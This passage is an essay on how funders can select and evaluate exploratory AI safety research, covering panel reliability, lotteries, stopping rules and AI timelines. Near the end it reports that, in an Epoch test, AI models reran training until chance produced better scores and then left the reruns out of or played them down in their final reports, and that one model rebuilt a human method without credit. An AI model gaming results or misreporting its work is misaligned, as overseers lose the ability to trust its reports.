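Panels often disagree about which proposals are best. Haining Wang (2026) reviews the evidence in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. Graves and colleagues, for example, simulated what would have happened if different reviewers had scored 2,705 Australian applications. Of the 620 that had won money, 59% would have lost it in at least some of the simulations. Discussion doesn't seem to help much. When Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels score the same 65 proposals, the panels' scores after their meetings agreed no better than the averages of their members'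 earlier scores.

Panels that agreed could still be wrong, so it matters more whether high scores predict good research. Lauer and colleagues looked at 6,873 grants from the National Institutes of Health's heart, lung and blood institute. When one grant led to a paper in the most-cited 10% and another didn't, the panel had ranked the successful one higher about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

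Nearly all such studies, however, cover only grants that were funded, because nobody can observe the results of research that never happened. They show that panels can't rank the proposals they liked, but they don't show whether the rejected ones were worse. One partial exception comes from a stimulus package that briefly gave the same funder more to spend. The funder used it to support 165 grants below its usual cut-off, and Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference in citations per dollar between these and 458 grants above the cut-off.

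Wang got round the problem by using a computer-science conference that publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Authors usually publish rejected papers somewhere else, so researchers can see how those papers did. Wang wanted to test the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one reviewer save a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a version since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Panels would usually have proposals that a golden ticket could save. In one Swiss competition, 22% of the unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line.

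Wang compared several ways to choose additional papers from 10,625 rejected ones, assuming the conference had room for 10% more than it accepted. Papers chosen for having the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers chosen because one reviewer liked them far more than the others did. This second group did about as well as papers chosen at random.

So a panel's average score contains some information even about the work the panel rejects. But these were finished papers, and results are presumably easier to judge than plans. Wang also had to infer enthusiasm from scores. A reviewer with only one ticket might use it on something they know a great deal about, and a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't show that.

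### Whether panels penalise novelty

Blue-skies researchers worry more specifically that experts mark down ideas unlike anything they know. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They gave each of 142 faculty members 15 proposals to score, chosen at random from 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Nobody knew who had written or was scoring each proposal.

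The researchers had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, then measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but a lot lowered it. In their basic model, which controlled for the applicant's record and the proposal's topic, going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by about 2.7 points out of 10. The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of this effect.

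Evaluators also scored proposals close to their own field about one point lower than distant ones, which Boudreau and colleagues attribute to experts seeing more of the flaws. If only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the average proposal's rank would have changed by more than 30 places out of 150. An applicant who happens to get specialist reviewers is therefore at a disadvantage.

Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel proposals were worse on average. Most new combinations of ideas haven't been tried before because they aren't any good. But for a funder who wants a few large successes, the chance of a large success matters more than the average. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed more than a million articles published in 2001 and called an article novel if it cited pairs of journals that no earlier article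 had cited together. The most novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the top 1% most cited in their field. This advantage is small in absolute terms, since if an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about 1.4%.

Highly novel papers were also less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to overtake the others. Much of the attention to novel papers came from outside their own field. A funder who judges work by its citations after two or three years will therefore be biased against the same work that the panel was biased against at the start.

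Neither study is about AI safety, and unusual pairs of keywords or journals are a crude measure of originality. Still, together they suggest that a panel following its usual practice will reject more unusual proposals than a hits-based funder should want.

### Drawing lots

Some funders choose among proposals of similar quality by lottery, because panels can't separate them. Usually reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder draws lots among the rest. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand are among the funders that have done this.

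The British Academy is running one of the largest trials of lottery funding. Since 2022 it has awarded its small research grants by lottery among the roughly 60% of applications that pass a quality check. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%, and that researchers of Asian heritage went from 11% of award holders to 17%. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know whether the research is better or worse.

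New Zealand's grant lottery let researchers run a proper experiment, because chance alone decided who got the money. Health economists at HERC in Oxford helped to follow 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years, but the results were inconclusive about whether funding affected their later output. An evaluation of an Austrian scheme, described in the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, suggests that a lottery weakens the link between being highly cited and winning a grant, which should help newcomers regardless of how good their ideas are.

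One German funder draws lots among applications, then has reviewers assess only the winners. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this approach costs 68% less than ordinary review, counting everyone's time. AI safety has few grantmakers, so a funder in the field might value this saving more than most.

A lottery can reject an excellent proposal and fund a mediocre one that every reviewer ranked below it. To limit this risk, the Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model that gives each proposal a range of possible ranks instead of a single one, as 冯 (2026) explains in *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*. The foundation funds the clear winners, rejects the clear losers and draws lots only among proposals near the funding line that it can't tell apart.

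Limiting the lottery to proposals that pass review seems best for exploratory work, and it fits Haining Wang's finding that average scores beat a lottery when the lottery included every rejected paper. But if reviewers mark down novelty, the strangest ideas will never enter the draw. A safety funder would also want reviewers to remove projects that might do serious harm, whatever their scores.

### BP's Venture Research unit

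Donald Braben, a British physicist, wanted to do without panels entirely. From 1980 to 1990 he ran the Venture Research unit at the oil company BP, which looked for people who might radically change how we think about something important. RAND Europe's *Venture Research* describes how it worked. Applicants sent in no more than a page, or just telephoned. The unit judged that roughly one proposal in ten might be transformative, and invited those applicants to talk at length in person. The researchers it funded could follow the work wherever it led.

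In *Peer review is not the best way to promote major breakthroughs*, Braben (2021) counts 14 breakthroughs from about 40 grants made by his unit, at a total cost of some £20 million. The unit had received around 10,000 proposals, and mainstream funders had already turned down almost all of those it chose. One grantee, the Oxford chemist Steve Davies, found small artificial enzymes that help to make molecules in only one of their two mirror-image forms. He set up a company to exploit them and sold it a decade later for £316 million.

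Most of this is hard to check, and even the basic numbers vary. RAND Europe's summary, which draws on Braben's own books, gives about 30 researchers and small teams. A letter to *The Times*, which Braben signed with 49 others, gives 37 groups over 13 years (the text is in Leake, 2015, *Innovative Science*). *Book review scientific freedom by Don Braben* gives 14 successes from 26 groups, at a cost of £30 million. Depending on which number is right, between 35% and 54% of the grants led to a breakthrough. Davies and the unit's former deputy director also signed the letter, so it isn't independent evidence.

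In *Venture research and diversity*, Hill couldn't find a full list of the people Braben had supported. He did find a list of 13 discoveries that Braben judged "transformational", made by 26 researchers. Only two of the names were women's, both listed for the same discovery. Three people had made all the choices after meeting the applicants, and Hill thinks such a process is very likely to favour people who resemble the selectors.

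The sale of Davies's company and the grantees' prizes are easy to verify. The claim that Venture Research was better than peer review is hard to verify because there was no comparison group. Mainstream funders had rejected these researchers, which shows that panels miss good people, but some of them might have found money at the next attempt. It would help to know what became of the several hundred applicants Braben interviewed and turned down. If they did nearly as well as the grantees, he was good at choosing whom to interview, but his final choices added little.

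Some independent evidence suggests that individuals can choose sensibly without a panel's approval. At ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, programme directors decide which proposals to fund. Goldstein and Kearney, whose work Haining Wang also reviews, found that the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and that this did not significantly harm the projects' short-term performance. This finding is much more modest than Braben's, but it didn't come from the people who ran the programme.

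University College London copied Braben's method, with Braben leading the selection, and by 2021 had chosen one person from about 50 applicants. That person, the biochemist Nick Lane, received about £150,000 to study the role of mitochondria in cells, and his work has since attracted over £5 million from elsewhere. This result is encouraging, but because Braben led the selection, we still don't know whether anyone else can use his method to choose well.

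### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took the more conventional route with its Alignment Project. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million available comes to an average of about £450,000 per project.

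About 7% of applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project succeeded, but 59% of those shortlisted did. More than nine in ten rejections happened at the first stage, when reviewers had very little information. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would deliver and when, 200 on the budget, and a list of the five most relevant previous outputs. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions.

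UK AISI judged these short applications by five criteria.

| Criterion | What the applicant had to show | Difficulty for exploratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims | Small, because the aims are broad |
| Feasible | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes | Large, because the outcomes are unknown |
| Innovative | A new approach, not an incremental improvement | None |
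| Actionable | Tangible outputs and a path to their use | Large, unless the output can be a finding of any kind |
| Likely to deliver | Expertise, a track record and a reasonable budget | Moderate for people new to alignment |

An applicant who wanted to find out what a model's persona is, or whether some geometric structure has anything to do with learning, would score well on innovation but badly on feasibility and actionability. They could invent expected outcomes. Most academics know how to do this, and reviewers know they do it, but scoring proposals this way rewards people for writing confidently about things they can't know.

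Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks with a research sponsor, an alignment expert who helped them sharpen their theory of change, plan and budget. This was probably useful because the fund was trying to attract mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, many of whom had never worked on alignment and had no reason to know where their ideas might fit until a sponsor told them. A panel that did not include the sponsors then assessed the full proposals.

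However, if the same small group of sponsors helps 101 applicants with their theories of change, those theories may start to look alike, leaving a fund that wanted a variety of ideas with projects that share its own staff's assumptions. It would be safer for the sponsor to explain why the area matters for safety and for the applicant to explain the question. The funder would still know what it was paying for, and the applicant wouldn't have to pretend to foresee a result. ARM Fund, a smaller AI safety fund, describes a similar approach in *Our grantmaking process*. Its grantmakers prefer a clear theory of change but will support good work whose case is vaguer.

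The Alignment Project's grant terms are harder to reconcile with exploration than its criteria are. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after receiving milestone reports, and at the end its staff check whether the project has met all the agreed outcomes. A researcher who dropped the original question for a better one would have to renegotiate or fail the check. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also assumed that projects would last four to six months, which would leave a newcomer to the field, such as an economist, little time to explore after learning what alignment researchers disagree about.

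The 60 projects are more varied than these rules might suggest. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how the rules and incentives around an AI system affect its behaviour, including what happens if its designers make it forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, to try to make the results of training easier to predict. They are also testing whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Companies that build more capable models would like to know that too, and none of the five criteria directly addresses harm.

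When UK AISI announced the grants, it promised to open applications for another round in the summer, but it did not. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The lack of a regular call matters more for exploratory applicants than for others, because reviewers are often unsure about an unusual idea the first time they see it, and a regular call lets applicants come back with a first result. It also lets a funder learn which of its criteria picked good projects before it chooses again.

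### Calls with a named topic

Other funders specify the problem themselves. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and two partners offered up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents working for different people interact (Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026)). The funders worry that such agents might collude or destabilise a market, even if each one is safe on its own.

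The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a call for proposals with two tiers. One offers up to $300,000 over one or two years for exploratory work and pilot studies, and the other offers up to $1 million for larger projects. Reviewers first consider whether a proposal fits the research agenda, which was inspired by three earlier papers, including one from Google DeepMind. They judge both tiers by the same criteria, which include milestones and deliverables that are "ambitious yet well-defined". Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, usually pays one year at a time, depending on progress towards the proposal's goals.

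A named topic makes selection easier because reviewers can compare similar proposals and are more likely to know the subject. It also steers people towards a problem they might have neglected. But it can only attract work on problems somebody has already noticed, and the funders here had noticed this one because they had written about it. The Alignment Project was more open, listing priority questions but also inviting projects on others.

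One criterion in the multi-agent call is whether there is reason to think that companies won't solve the problem anyway for commercial reasons. Other funders of exploratory work could borrow it, because applicants can address it without predicting any results. It also screens out some of the research most likely to speed up AI development, since companies usually want to pay for that themselves.

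### How long to wait for a sign

Once the work has begun, a funder has to decide how much to read into a lack of results. Suppose a research direction has a 20% chance of being fruitful. If it is, then each year there is a 40% chance that it will show a sign of this, such as a prediction that comes true. If it isn't, it never shows one. After t years without a sign, the chance that the direction is fruitful is

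0.2 × 0.6ᵗ ÷ (0.2 × 0.6ᵗ + 0.8)

| Years without a sign | Chance that the direction is fruitful | Share of fruitful directions still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 13% | 60% |
| 2 | 8% | 36% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 4 | 3% | 13% |

Two years without results are fairly strong evidence against a research direction, cutting the chance that it is fruitful from 20% to about 8%. But a funder who always stopped after one year without results would close 60% of the fruitful directions, and one who stopped after two would still close 36%.

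Two weeks without a sign are almost no evidence against a direction. If a fruitful direction has a 3% chance of showing a sign in that time, which is slightly generous given 40% a year, the probability that the direction is fruitful falls only from 20% to 19.5%. The DeepMind interpretability team's two-week time-box is still reasonable, because the team uses it for questions that people can begin to answer in days. If a fruitful question has a 40% chance of showing a sign every two weeks, two time-boxes without one are as informative as two years in the table. A review date should therefore depend on how quickly signs could appear if the idea were right, and funders can ask applicants for that estimate even when applicants can't say what the sign would be.

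Whether to stop also depends on what else the researchers could do. Suppose they could switch to a new direction with the same 20% chance, but would need a year to learn the subject first. After one year without a sign, they have an 8.3% chance of seeing one in the next two years if they stay and an 8% chance if they switch, so staying is slightly better. After two years without a sign, the chance if they stay falls to 5.3%, so they should switch. If they could start on the new direction immediately, they should switch after the first year. A researcher who has spent five years learning an unusual branch of mathematics, and would need a long time to learn another subject, therefore has more reason to persist than one who could start a different experiment within days.

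Signs of progress can also be misleading. If a fruitless direction has a 10% chance of producing a false sign each year, a sign in the first year raises the chance that the direction is fruitful only to 50%. Researchers who badly want a result will see false signs more often. Researchers testing sparse autoencoders as detectors, for example, repeatedly mistook weak results for promising ones.

It helps to fix the stopping rule before the work starts. The funder and the researchers could write down the review date, what would count as a sign of progress, and who will decide. They can't list every sign in advance, so the rule should let an independent reviewer accept one that nobody expected. A fixed rule also protects the researchers, since a funder that has agreed to wait two years can't withdraw after one because it has lost confidence.

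### What to look for in the meantime

Most grant agreements set result milestones, such as a detector that reaches 90% accuracy by June. Exploratory work is better suited to learning milestones, which require the team to find something out. For example, the Timaeus researchers might have promised to find out within a year whether their estimate of the learning coefficient changes when a small model acquires a new ability. Either answer would have met that milestone, whereas a result milestone would have required a yes. A team that needs a yes may choose an easier question or overstate its findings.

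A failed experiment is informative only if a right idea would probably have passed. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being right, and a wrong idea would pass the test 10% of the time. If a right idea would pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers the idea's chance to 2.7%, and the funder can close the project with some confidence. If a right idea would pass only 30% of the time, because the method is still crude, a failure lowers the chance only to about 16%. Funders often treat these two failures alike. Before the test, they could ask the team and somebody outside it how much a failure would surprise them.

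Interest from other researchers is a poor guide to the progress of novel research in its early years, as Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found with citations, even though researchers have to give up their own time to follow someone's work. Interest can also come from fashion. Sparse autoencoders attracted many researchers before anybody had shown that they beat simpler methods at a practical task. A more informative sign is that outsiders have used a result in a way that would have failed if the result were wrong. Interest from another field is also encouraging, since highly novel papers get a larger share of their citations from outside their own field than equally cited ordinary papers do. Interest from teams that train more capable models, however, may be a reason to worry.

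An outside review can help if the funder designs it well. In another study that Haining Wang cites, Sorrell and colleagues found that the average of several reviewers' scores predicted a funding board's decisions much better than one reviewer's score did, with little improvement beyond four reviewers. The board's decisions may have been wrong, but a small group of independent reviewers is at least less erratic than one person. Discussion seems to add little agreement, so the funder should collect the reviewers' opinions before they talk.

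The funder should also choose a mixture of close experts and outsiders as reviewers. If close experts see more flaws, the funder can rely on them to find mistakes but should expect harsh scores and shouldn't compare them directly with outsiders' scores. For some work there may be hardly anyone to ask, as Open Philanthropy found in 2016 when it tried to review the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It may then be better to ask reviewers a narrower question, such as whether the theorem is correct and new, and let the funder judge its importance.

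### Grading grants afterwards

Funders rarely go back to see how their grants turned out. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked two rounds of grants from one of the main AI safety funders at least two years after they were made. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done so. In the larger round, the fund had given $875,150 to 21 recipients, chosen by a mixture of independent voting and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

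Sempere searched the internet for each recipient and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. He put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found that intuitively disappointing, but said it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The rate in his table is slightly higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48% of the grants and 41% of the money) doing at least as well as expected.

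Between 48% and 74% of the grants met expectations, depending on whether the six with very little information all failed or all succeeded. Sempere at first took silence as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder that uses a stopping rule could easily make the same mistake, so it should ask researchers about their progress before concluding that they have learnt nothing.

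The ratings are also a weak measure of how much good the grants did. One of Sempere's two public examples is Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His views per video grew from about 20,000 to an average of 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he pointed out that the videos matter only if they lead to something else, such as new researchers or donors, and that this is hard to measure. Exploratory research would be harder to grade than either the videos or Sempere's other example, a community centre in Moscow, because it has no audience to count.

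Sempere also noticed that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. Funders could respond by asking for a track record, as most already do. But people then have to work unpaid before anyone will support them, and someone with a really new question can't have a record of answering it.

He decided not to publish his assessment of each grant. He thought most recipients had taken a risky bet in good faith, and that a public verdict of failure could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. He showed a private version to some of the fund's members, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. That seems a sensible compromise, because people who expect public grades will choose safer projects, which would defeat the purpose of funding exploratory work.

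### Prizes and retroactive funding

A prize lets a funder pay only for success, so it doesn't have to predict which programmes will succeed. But the funder must announce in advance what it will pay for. It can do that for directed research on a problem with a clear answer, such as a proof or a detector, but not for a discovery that nobody has thought of yet.

A prize for good questions is more promising. Boudreau and colleagues' competition was partly a prize of this kind. The medical school paid $2,500 for each of the 12 best proposals, $30,000 in total, and got 150 ideas to choose from before it committed any money to research. The winners also had better odds of sharing in $1 million of later grants, so the prizes alone may not explain the response.

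With retroactive funding, the funder waits to see what turned out to be useful and then pays the people who did it. This suits blue-skies research better than an ordinary prize does, because researchers don't have to say beforehand what they will find. But they have to cover their own costs in the meantime. A project that costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of success needs a reward of $2 million just to break even on average, and 95% of the people who try it will get nothing. Few researchers can afford that risk. Investors could pay them upfront in return for a share of any reward, but the investors would then have to judge which unproven projects are worth backing, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do this better than a grantmaker.

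Retroactive funding is also risky when research can do damage. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $10 million of good and a 10% chance of doing $20 million of harm. On average, it makes the world worse off by $1 million. But if the funder pays the full value of any benefit and can't collect anything for harm, the researcher earns $1 million on average, so the project is still attractive. To prevent this, the funder would have to refuse to reward projects that looked too dangerous at the start, even if they turned out well. Somebody would then have to judge each project as it looked at the start, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid.

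### Separating good judgement from luck

When successes are rare, grading people by results mostly measures luck. Suppose 100 grantmakers each make ten grants. Ninety of them are ordinary, and each of their grants has a 5% chance of a major success. The other ten are talented, and each of their grants has a 10% chance. On average, about eight of the ordinary grantmakers will have two or more successes. About three of the talented ones will too, but three or four will have none. If a donor funded only the grantmakers with two or more successes, about three quarters of them would be ordinary ones who got lucky.

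The same is true of researchers. Someone who made a poor bet and got lucky will look like a visionary, and will probably find it easy to raise money for another poor bet. Results are still some evidence of talent. In the example, 10% of all the grantmakers are talented, compared with about 25% of those with two successes. But a donor would need to see many more grants per person to be confident that someone is talented, and few people in AI safety have made that many in areas where the results are clear.

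A funder can learn faster by grading its decisions as well as their results. It could give old applications to reviewers who don't know how the projects turned out and ask which they would fund. This is similar to Shlegeris's question about which research directions had been good bets at the time. Reviewers in a small field will recognise some of the projects, so this would work best for obscure projects or with reviewers from neighbouring fields. The funder could also ask researchers to record what they expect and why at each review date, so that someone could later judge whether they changed their minds for good reasons. Researchers whose careful work had failed could then show these records to the next funder as evidence of their judgement.

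## Whether short timelines and AI researchers change the case

Funders need years to tell good judgement from luck, and the Howard Hughes biologists took four or five years to pull ahead. AI safety may not have that long. If someone builds a misaligned superintelligence in 2030, a theory of alignment that arrives in 2031 will be too late to help. But AI systems are doing a growing share of research, and they might make a six-year programme much shorter.

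### A six-year programme or a one-year project

Suppose a six-year programme is worth 10 units if researchers finish it before very capable AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. A one-year project is worth 2 units and has a 90% chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 1.8 units on average. The programme is worth more on average if its chance of finishing in time is above 18%. A funder who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will arrive first would therefore still be right to choose the programme.

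This sum assumes that both pieces of work succeed. If the programme has a 25% chance of working and the project an 80% chance, the programme needs a 58% chance of being in time.

The calculation also leaves out cost. If both cost the same per year, the programme's money would pay for six projects in a row, worth 12 units even if AI never arrived. With a 10% chance of arrival each year, the six projects would be worth 8.4 units on average and the programme 5.3. For the programme to be worth more than the projects, its value before allowing for that chance would have to be about 16 units. Someone who believes in breakthroughs would reply that a breakthrough can be worth far more than 16 units, and that a sixth small project rarely adds as much as the first.

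Partial results raise the programme's value. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI arrives in the second half of the six years, when the work so far would be worth 2 units. That adds 0.8 units to the programme's average value, so in the original calculation it would need only a 10% chance of finishing in time. Some research produces useful intermediate results, as singular learning theory did when researchers could estimate the learning coefficient in small models, but a half-finished proof may be worth nothing.

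### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work on future catastrophes does the most good. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people can't see distant problems clearly. Early researchers may therefore work on the wrong risk, or solve something that others would have solved later with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

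Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. Ord's examples include changing a field's direction, training people and attracting more of them. He also considered that some research has stages that must be done in order (serial depth), so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least certain about this effect, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting at most a couple of years early.

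When Ord was writing, surveyed experts thought human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended building up the field first and leaving most of the specific research for later. For anyone who now expects very capable AI within a few years, the time for that specific research has come. Blue-skies research doesn't fit neatly into either category. A theorem about one training method is wasted if developers abandon the method, but a discovery that the whole field has been asking the wrong question changes its direction and is most valuable early.

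Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added the effect of neglectedness. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One extra researcher then matters less the more work the problem will receive in total. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on its safety, so each of them counts for more. Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"):

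value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (P soon ÷ P later) × (N soon ÷ N later) × (R later ÷ R soon)

The value of safety work for AI that comes soon, compared with AI that comes later, depends on how probable each case is, how well aimed today's work is likely to be, and how much total effort the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. The median guesses of one researcher's colleagues at Oxford were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work would be 1.5 times as well aimed if it came soon, and that the problem would have received 10 times as much effort if it came later. Together, these guesses made work on the soon case about three times as valuable, even though the colleagues thought AI would probably come later.

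In his other model, extra work today attracts more work in future, and work on the later problem came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on the sooner one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. Individual guesses also varied widely, with estimates of the ratio of total effort running from 1.4 to 30, so using another person's guesses could reverse the answer.

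### What forecasters expect now

In March 2026, Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should have short or long timelines, because informed people disagree too much and even individual forecasters admit to enormous uncertainty. One of his examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

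| Forecaster | What they forecast | Median year | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Surveyed superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2047 | Not given |
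| Surveyed experts | The same | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

The survey dates assume that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Forecasts also change quickly. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, nearly all the forecasters who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, and all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that its forecasters shortened their timelines slightly again in August.

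A six-year programme that starts now would end around January 2033. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 37% chance that the AI he describes won't have arrived by then. Ord puts the chance of arrival in the next five years at only about 20%, so he would give the programme roughly a 75% chance of finishing first. Both figures are well above 18%.

Irving's forecast of superintelligence in two to three years is a harder case. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within two and a half years, with the same chance each year until it does. They would give the six-year programme a 19% chance of finishing in time and the one-year project a 76% chance. The programme would still be slightly ahead, at 1.9 units against 1.5.

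Short timelines alone therefore don't rule out slow research, because a large enough benefit makes up for a low chance of being in time. They matter much more once a funder includes the chance of failure. If the programme needs a 58% chance of being in time, someone who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast should fund the project, and someone who accepts Ord's should fund the programme.

Neglectedness may also favour different work than it did in 2015. Ord thinks people working on AI risk already hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. With his one-in-five chance for the next five years, the first ratio in Cotton-Barratt's formula is 0.25, so work aimed at those years is more valuable only if the other two ratios multiply to more than four. They might, because the field is growing fast and would do far more work in twenty years than in five. But if the field grows that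 much, people who find good questions now will also influence many more researchers.

Ord lists foundational research among the slow activities that can be well worth doing. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an effect. He now thinks this argument was weak, because a one-in-five chance of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

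### Why theory might suit AI researchers

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research. Its founders point out that since late 2025 coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) have become good enough to run experiments, and that AI models began to do original mathematics during 2026.

AI agents can produce ideas faster than people can check them, so the founders worry that real progress will be hard to tell from apparent progress. They think theory helps because it lets researchers check ideas mathematically as well as experimentally. Researchers build a theory to explain their experiments, use it to make a prediction, and test the prediction in new experiments.

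Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. An experiment passes 90% of the right ideas and 10% of the wrong ones, leaving 90 of each, so half the ideas that pass are right. A theoretical check with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the experiment's, would then leave 81 right ideas and 9 wrong ones, so 90% would be right. If the theory and the experiment rely on the same mistaken assumption, the second check will help much less.

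Theory also lets researchers study systems that don't exist yet. Irving told 80,000 Hours that alignment researchers need ways to "buy the future". The labs do this by experimenting on their most capable models. Researchers can also design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect in superintelligence, or describe a superintelligent system mathematically and work out whether a supervision method would work. Irving says nobody can yet prove that any current method would work on a superintelligent system, even in a toy setting.

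Resolution sums up its case as "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", which overstates what a proof can do here. A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold, and the founders concede that their theories will be so simplified that experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof.

They also concede that AI systems lack the research taste of the best people, which human researchers acquire through long experience and mentoring. Someone has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and the founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They compare their plan to universities giving successful young scientists larger laboratories so that one person's taste guides more work. At Resolution, AI systems would take the place of the junior scientists. Resolution also wants to record the choices its researchers make so that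 models can learn from them.

### Clear problems and open ones

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This is the founders' main example of mathematical progress, and AI systems solved much better-known problems later that year. So theory, long the slowest kind of safety research, may now speed up more than experiments, which still need time on expensive chips.

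In each of these cases, people had already stated the problem precisely and could check the answer. Resolution's founders point out that the Erdős successes came from running a finished system on many well-defined problems. They expect their own work to look more like ordinary programming with AI, in which people and models take turns and slowly build something large.

AI is also improving quickly at well-specified engineering. In a small trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

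AI has done much worse when it has to find its own approach. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen this method.

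On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for this. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

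Epoch then tried two newer models whose training data probably included descriptions of the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so these models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. One was how chatbot personas are structured and how far people can control them, which is close to the question Lu's team began with. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of AI usage, extra money for chips and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the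 results as if reviewing for a major conference.

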